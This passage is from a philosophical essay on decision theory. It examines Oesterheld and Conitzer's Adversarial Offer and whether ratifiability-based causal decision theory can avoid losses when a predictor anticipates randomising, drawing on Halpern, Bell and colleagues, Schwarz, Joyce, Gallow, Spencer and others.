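A causal decision theorist might object that sellers can't tell when people randomise in their heads. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting this is less realistic than predicting a definite choice, and they imagine a scanner that picks up the brain activity of someone thinking "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe". The ratificationist could insist that a rational buyer must be able to randomise without anyone foreseeing or noticing it, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that he might as well declare all Newcomb-like cases impossible or irrelevant. Their reply is fair for ordinary buyers, because a buyer who can hide his choice of box from the seller doesn't need the ratifiability rule to protect him from her.

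### When a ratifiable mixture must exist

Two conditions together guarantee that some mixture is ratifiable, as Halpern proved. The first is that randomising costs nothing: in any given state of the world, tossing between two acts brings the outcomes of those acts with the chosen probabilities, and no further penalty. The second is that randomising is not evidence of anything in its own right. If someone performs A with probability α and B otherwise, then

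P(K | mixture) = α · P(K | A) + (1 − α) · P(K | B)

The earlier seller, who runs a copy of the buyer's program and falsifies one result in four, meets the second condition if the copy draws its own random numbers. If the buyer picks a box by tossing a fair coin, she predicts each box with probability 0.4375 and declining with probability 0.125. Each box then contains money with probability 0.5625, so the buyer's expected profit is $0.6875. This is more than before because she sometimes predicts declining and fills both boxes.

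In his proof, Halpern takes any mixture x and collects all the mixtures that look best to someone who has learned that he will choose x. If x belongs to its own collection, it is ratifiable. Under the two conditions, every collection has at least one member and includes every blend of its members, and the value of each option changes gradually as x changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some x belongs to its own collection. The same theorem can be used to prove John Nash's result that games have equilibria in mixed strategies.

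The two punishing sellers each break one of the conditions. The one who watches for the coin penalises tossing it. The one who predicts randomising does not penalise the toss itself, since she has already filled or emptied the boxes, but the buyer's intention to toss is strong evidence that they are empty. Averaging his beliefs about the two definite purchases would not reveal this.

An agent can be left with no ratifiable option even when the evidence that randomising provides isn't bad news. In an example of Halpern's, a very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two free boxes, red or blue, she expects the agent to leave. Choosing by a fair coin is ratifiable. But suppose she also puts the money in the red box whenever she predicts randomising. Anyone who expects to randomise would then rather take the red box outright, and anyone who expects to take one box outright would rather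 have the other, so nothing is ratifiable. Yet an agent who chose red with probability 0.99 would win about $990 on average.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a more general result in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They studied programs that learn by trial and error which acts bring rewards, in settings where the reward depends on both the act and the program's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its acts). If the reward depends continuously on the policy, so that small changes in the probabilities never make the reward jump, at least one policy is ratifiable. If the reward can jump, there may be no ratifiable policy.

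They think continuity realistic because a predictor who has a program's source code may still be unable to work out its exact probabilities. She can always estimate them by running the program a number of times, and then her response changes gradually with the probabilities. A seller limited in this way can still punish randomising. Suppose she runs the buyer's program twice, leaves both boxes empty if the results differ, and otherwise fills them by the usual rule. The ratifiable mixture is to buy each box with probability 0.237 and decline with probability 0.527. Each box then contains money if both runs chose the other box or both declined, which has probability

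0.237² + 0.527² ≈ 1/3

The buyer therefore breaks even on average, just as they would by declining. Declining can be part of the mixture here because both boxes may be empty.

If the seller runs the program ten times and punishes any disagreement among the runs, the buyer declines about 90% of the time. More runs bring that figure closer to 100%, but it never reaches 100%, because a buyer who was certain to decline would expect both boxes to be full. In the limiting case, the seller detects every mixture. She then fills both boxes for a buyer who is certain to decline but leaves both empty for one with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of buying, and because of this jump there is no longer a ratifiable mixture.

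A ratifiable option can't lose the buyer money on average if his beliefs are accurate and the seller can't foresee the toss. He could always decline, so an option worth less than $0 wouldn't be ratifiable. But another option may earn him more. Against the seller who runs the program twice, he could buy each box with probability 0.1 and decline otherwise, for an average gain of $0.19 per offer. That mixture is unratifiable because, on learning that he would use it, he would expect each box to contain money with probability 0.65 and would prefer to buy one for certain.

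Bell and colleagues found a corresponding limit for a program that learns by estimating the value of each act and increasingly favouring the one it rates highest. Such a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which may be worse than another available policy, and sometimes it never settles. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, cite this result as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly.

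### Is it fair to predict a coin toss?

When Oesterheld posted the argument on an online forum in January 2021, one reader objected to the seller who punishes predicted randomising. The reader argued that a fair predictor may predict what the agent does, or draw a finite number of samples from the agent's probabilities, but may not respond merely to the fact that the agent will randomise. A predictor could equally well punish agents it expects to use a particular decision theory, and any theory can be made to fail in this way. Another commenter compared the case to a maths exam that marks the working as well as the answer. A student could do the real thinking on scrap paper and treat the neat working as part of the answer, so the marking scheme would reveal little about which way of thinking is best.

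A third commenter replied that people sometimes can predict randomising, and that losing money to them is a real defect in a theory. Oesterheld answered that a probability distribution over acts is behaviour. He agreed that it is unfair to punish an agent for the theory it uses or for the kind of arithmetic it performs. But an agent that may randomise chooses a distribution, and predicting that distribution is like predicting an act when randomising isn't allowed. He would exclude randomness that doesn't affect what the agent does, such as tossing a coin to decide which option to evaluate first.

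Oesterheld seems right about this. How often a buyer would take each box is a fact about his conduct, which anyone could check by repeating the offer. The exam comparison supports the point, since the probabilities are part of what the buyer hands in. Oesterheld did concede to the objecting reader that the argument does not work against a predictor who only draws samples, citing the theorem of Bell and colleagues. So the seller who leaves a ratificationist without advice has to respond to the difference between a tiny chance of buying and no chance at all, which no finite number of samples can reliably reveal. The seller who watches for the coin only has to respond to something the buyer does in front of her, so the complaint about unfair predictions does not apply to her.

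## Replies from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, the year the Adversarial Offer appeared in print, Schwarz replied on his blog that Oesterheld and Conitzer had criticised a version of CDT that he does not hold. Their buyer ranks the boxes by the beliefs he had before deliberating. In Schwarz's version, an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment the buyer chooses it. The buyer knows by then what he is about to do, so this condition amounts to the ratifiability requirement. It rules out buying either box and also rules out declining. Schwarz advises the buyer to remain undecided.

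Schwarz says he knows of nobody who has defended the version of CDT he rejects, and suggests calling it "strawman CDT". J. Dmitri Gallow replied in a comment that he had heard people defend it in conversation.

Schwarz treats indecision as a state of mind that causes acts, as a decision does, except that chance determines which act results. A buyer who is evenly torn between the boxes ends up with each one half the time. If the seller cannot foresee which, being torn is as good as tossing a fair coin, and the buyer gains $0.50 on average. Neither box looks better to the buyer than staying torn, so the state is stable. A follower of EDT declines the offer and gains nothing.

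Whether he should pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel the offer depends on what he expects to happen on Tuesday:

| What he expects on Tuesday | Value of Tuesday's offer | Pay on Monday? |
|---|---|---|
| To be torn, with an outcome the seller cannot foresee | $0.50 | No |
| To decline | $0 | No |
| To buy a box, with the seller right 75% of the time | −$0.25 | Yes |

In the cases in between, he expects to be torn and the seller guesses his box correctly with probability g. Tuesday's offer is then worth $2 − $3g, so paying makes sense only if g is above about 0.733.

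Schwarz denies that CDT permits the certain loss. Only a buyer who expects to buy a box has reason to pay on Monday, and Schwarz's version of CDT doesn't permit buying one, so paying is a precaution against a mistake the buyer expects to make. This seems right, since Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves say that a follower of EDT would take the same precaution. But the reply requires a theory on which buying is a mistake, and that is harder to establish when the seller can predict how the buyer's indecision will end.

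### If the seller can foresee how indecision ends

Being torn is now worth −$0.25, but a torn buyer still values buying either box outright at $0.50 or more. The indecision is therefore unstable, and so is every definite choice. Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, but he gives no rule that implies it. He can also understand the view that the norms of rationality don't settle what to do here. If so, they don't forbid buying, and a buyer who expects to buy could pay on Monday without violating any norm on either day. Schwarz is "not sure how bad that would be".

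Schwarz's earlier post, *Dicing with death*, contains a rule that would support his intuition. It discusses Arif Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, in which the traveller can pay a small fee to toss a coin that Death cannot predict. If Death can predict how the traveller's indecision will end, no state is stable. Remaining undecided means certain death, each city looks worse than the other once the traveller has chosen it, and the fee makes tossing the coin look worse than going straight to either city. Schwarz suggests that we can still rank these unstable states by how much each is worth to someone in it. By that measure, tossing the coin is best.

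In the Adversarial Offer, the same measure assigns $0 to declining and −$0.25 to buying or being torn, so the buyer declines. It also helps him against the seller who notices one coin toss in a hundred, because tossing is then worth $0.485 and ranks first. If he returned to orthodox CDT instead, he would buy a box outright and lose money. But EDT uses these same values, so he still has to explain why he should use them only when no option is stable.

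Another of Schwarz's suggestions leads to the opposite result. In his post on problems without equilibria, he considers treating a group of options as a single option whose value is the average of its members' values. The rule would select the best group that is ratifiable in this sense, and would permit any member of it if indecision among them is unstable.

Suppose the seller's errors split evenly and the buyer gives equal probability to each option in a group. If he supposes that he will buy one of the boxes, each is worth $0.6875 to him. That is more than declining is worth, and more than the average of about $0.67 for the group of all three options. The rule therefore permits buying either box, which loses him $0.25 on average. Schwarz offered the rule only as a possibility, and his own objection to averaging the values of an undecided person's options counts against it. The average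 doesn't account for the seller's ability to predict which option in the group the buyer will choose.

### A ratifiable choice that loses money

Schwarz's reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer also discusses a case from Gallow's 2021 paper *Escaping the Cycle*, in which the ratifiability rule itself leads to a loss. Someone takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has already predicted both choices. She has put nothing in the box she expects him to end up with, put $100 in the next one, and arranged for the remaining box to cost him $100.

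Suppose he has taken box A:

| If he learns that he will | Keep A | Swap for B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | $40 |
| Swap for B | −$100 | −$60 |

Only swapping is ratifiable, so a ratificationist swaps and pays $60 for an empty box. The loss is certain if the predictor never errs. A follower of EDT keeps box A and breaks even. No fallback rule for cases without a ratifiable option can help, because the second choice has a ratifiable option and the three boxes in the first choice are exactly alike.

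Schwarz finds Gallow's case more troubling than the Adversarial Offer. He answers that the predictor treats followers of the two theories differently, as in Newcomb's problem. Someone who will swap finds that his first box would have cost him $100, while someone who will keep it finds that it costs him nothing. That description is fair, but it means a ratificationist can't claim that ratifiable choices never lead to an avoidable loss. In the Adversarial Offer, a ratifiable choice is safe because declining is worth $0 whatever the seller predicted. Gallow's case has no such option.

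### Equilibrium in belief

Frank Arntzenius in 2008 and Jim Joyce in 2012 also made stability the standard for rational deliberation, but they applied it to a person's beliefs about what he will do. Abelard Podgorski describes their view in *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022). As in Skyrms's model, the person shifts his beliefs towards whichever option looks better, and on their view rational deliberation ends when he has no reason to shift them further.

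The buyer would end up giving probability one half to each box and zero to declining. This doesn't settle which box he should take, and Podgorski asks whether the view has replaced a practical question with one about what to believe. The view does not advise the buyer to pick a box at random in his head, which he might be unable to do or might have to pay for. One possible answer, which Podgorski finds in Joyce's work, is that a decision just is a belief that makes itself true, so a divided belief can count as a kind of decision, though this still doesn't determine which box the buyer takes.

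Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gave more definite guidance. His version of CDT always evaluates options by a person's current beliefs, but allows the person to act on the evaluation only under two conditions. The beliefs must include all the available evidence about what the person's acts would cause, and they must be consistent with the person being confident of maximising expected utility. In unstable cases, only equilibrium beliefs meet both conditions. Every option that still has positive probability then has the same expected utility, and the person may pick any of them.

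If the seller can foresee which box the buyer picks, following this guidance loses $0.25 on average. It permits buying either box but not declining, which looks at least $0.50 worse in equilibrium. A buyer who knows on Monday that he will deliberate this way should pay the 20 cents, so he again takes a certain loss. Joyce's requirement that the buyer use all the available evidence doesn't prevent this, because the buyer learns which box he has picked only by picking it.

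Schwarz avoids this result by counting the seller's foresight as a defect of being undecided. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow warned against doing this by treating indecision as a further option. If the traveller in Death in Damascus could also choose to remain undecided, and this meant certain death, the equilibrium would give that option probability zero and each city probability one half. But a traveller who gives each city probability one half is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but maintained that it can still be the solution to a decision problem and that any theory recommending it must take account of its disadvantages.

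### Wavering as a substitute for a coin

Joyce's buyer loses money because the seller can predict how he will pick, but his reasoning might be too unstable to predict. Neal (2026) defends CDT in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* and argues that Newcomb insurance, a sequential version of Newcomb's problem that Ahmed described in 2014, could arise only if the predictor simulated the participant's thoughts. CDT reasoning can then keep reversing itself, so the participant in effect randomises, and forbidding him to randomise would amount to forbidding him to follow CDT. Neal only suggests that this might extend to the Adversarial Offer.

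The argument is most plausible for humans, the participants in Neal's standard problem, because small disturbances could make a wavering person and his simulation stop at different points. The argument fails for the deterministic program in the 2021 paper because the seller has its code. Suppose the program switches boxes each time it compares them, and buys whichever it favours after 1,001 comparisons. Someone without the code might find its choice unpredictable, but the seller can run the code and get the same box. Without a limit on comparisons, the program would keep its money only because it would never choose.

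Neal could reply that a program that stops at an arbitrary point has not followed CDT, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's objection to excluding every such program from CDT also applies to this reply.

### A buyer who might be the prediction

If the seller predicts by running a copy of the buyer, he may wonder whether he is the copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore what CDT recommends to someone with such doubts. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the chooser thinks it equally likely that he is the real chooser or the predictor's simulation. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If he is real, it costs him $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

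0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Cooper and colleagues ask when beliefs of this kind lead a CDT agent to the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They let the agent randomise, partly because the ratificationist CDT they use "does not work well when randomisation is not possible".

Suppose the seller in the Adversarial Offer predicts a deterministic buyer's choice by running a copy of him, and falsifies one result in four, splitting the errors evenly between the other two options. The buyer gives probability one half to being the copy and treats the other's choice as fixed. If he expects to decline, buying a box would gain him $1.625 on average if he is real and cost nothing if he is the copy, because the real buyer will decline anyway. Declining is therefore unratifiable. If he expects to take box 1, choosing box 2 is better in either role, because the real buyer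 would probably find money in box 2, and the copy would probably cause the seller to put money in box 1. The same reasoning rules out box 2, so the buyer has no ratifiable option even if he suspects he is a copy.

Believing that he might be a copy helps a buyer who can randomise independently of his copies. Suppose the seller runs the program twice and leaves both boxes empty if the results differ. Without this belief, the buyer's ratifiable mixture only breaks even, although another mixture would earn $0.19. If he gives probability one third to being real and one third to being each of the copies, he also counts the effect that a copy's answer has on the boxes. It is then ratifiable to buy each box with probability 0.103 and otherwise decline, which earns him the $0.19. This is an instance of an earlier result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, on which Cooper and colleagues build.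 Under that result, the policy that is best in advance is always compatible with CDT and beliefs of this kind when all the predictions come from exact copies.

Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to predictors who do not run copies of the agent, provided that the prediction depends continuously on the policy. A seller who detects even the slightest randomising does not meet this condition. They found discontinuous cases in which no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation guarantee that CDT is compatible with the best policy. They also assume that the agents in the problem randomise independently each time they act, which excludes a seller whose copy reproduces the buyer's coin toss.

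These beliefs also commit a ratificationist to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and many people adopted CDT because they thought that choice was wrong. And if the seller predicts from shopping records, it is hard to see why he should suspect that he is her prediction. Cooper and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that a person should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as he does. But it isn't obvious that this reason applies when the seller is wrong one time in four.

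### Grading options by how far they fall short

The graded rules of Barnett and Gallow, which favour the option that comes closest to being ratifiable, require neither a coin nor doubts about who one is. For a choice between two options, Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, writes the grade of A against B as

R(A, B) = U_A(A) − U_A(B)

In the Adversarial Offer, declining loses a pairwise comparison with either box however the seller's errors are distributed. An agent who buys a box expects to do $0.25 worse than by declining, while an agent who declines expects to do at least $1.25 worse than by buying either box. Podgorski uses the same rule for two options, and in *Tournament Decision Theory* he proposes to settle choices among more options by the overall results of these pairwise comparisons. Declining comes last whether we count wins or add up the grades.

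If we instead compare each option with the best of its rivals, the distribution of errors matters. Let t be the probability that the seller predicted the other box, given that the buyer buys one. The other box is then worth $2 − $3t to him, so his purchase falls short of it by $2.25 − $3t. Suppose that when he declines, her errors are split evenly between the boxes:

| When she is wrong about a purchase, she predicted | Buying falls short by | Declining falls short by | Verdict |
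|---|---|---|---|
| Always that he would decline | $2.25 | $1.625 | Decline |
| Each alternative equally often | $1.875 | $1.625 | Decline |
| Always the other box | $1.50 | $1.625 | Buy |

The verdict changes when t is about 0.208, where five in six of the seller's wrong predictions about purchases named the other box. It is strange that the buyer's decision to purchase should depend on which wrong predictions she makes, since she earns an average of $0.25 from a purchase in every row.

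A seller can avoid the question of how to extend the rule by offering only one box. She charges $1 for it and puts $3 inside if she predicts that the buyer will decline. Her predictions are again 75% accurate. Someone who will buy expects to lose $0.25 by buying, so buying falls short of declining by $0.25. Someone who will decline expects buying to be worth 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25, so declining falls short of buying by $1.25. Buying has the smaller shortfall, so the graded rule requires it, and the buyer loses $0.25 on average.

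With accuracy c and a prize of x dollars, buying falls short by 1 − (1 − c)x and declining by cx − 1. The graded rule therefore recommends buying whenever the prize is above $2, and the seller profits as long as it is below $1/(1 − c). The range between these two values is the same as in the two-box offer to a follower of orthodox CDT. With a single box, however, orthodox CDT recommends declining to someone who is already nearly sure that he will buy, because he expects the box to be empty. The graded rule ignores how likely he thinks he is to buy, so it recommends buying in every case.

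In his comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow defended this approach by saying that a rational choice aims to make the world better, even if it brings terrible news about the world. The rule isn't arbitrary, since someone who declines the single box forgoes an average gain of $1.25. But a buyer who follows it will rarely find the money, because the seller usually leaves the box empty for people who will buy.

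Jack Spencer raises a different objection, that the graded rule can forbid an option the chooser knows is best. Gallow illustrates this with Amelia, who must choose between two envelopes. If a predictor predicted that she would take the first, he put $1 in it and nothing in the second. If he predicted that she would take the second, he put $2 in it and nothing in the first. Suppose she knows that she will take the first envelope and that he predicted correctly. She then knows that the first envelope is better, but the rule requires her to take the second. Gallow accepts this consequence and argues that orthodox CDT and Spencer's own theory have it too.

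Spencer's theory does better in the one-box offer. As Gallow summarises it, when each of two options would look worse than the other once chosen, a person should take the one with the higher value supposing he chooses it. Declining is worth $0 supposing he declines, and buying is worth −$0.25 supposing he buys, so on this theory he should decline.
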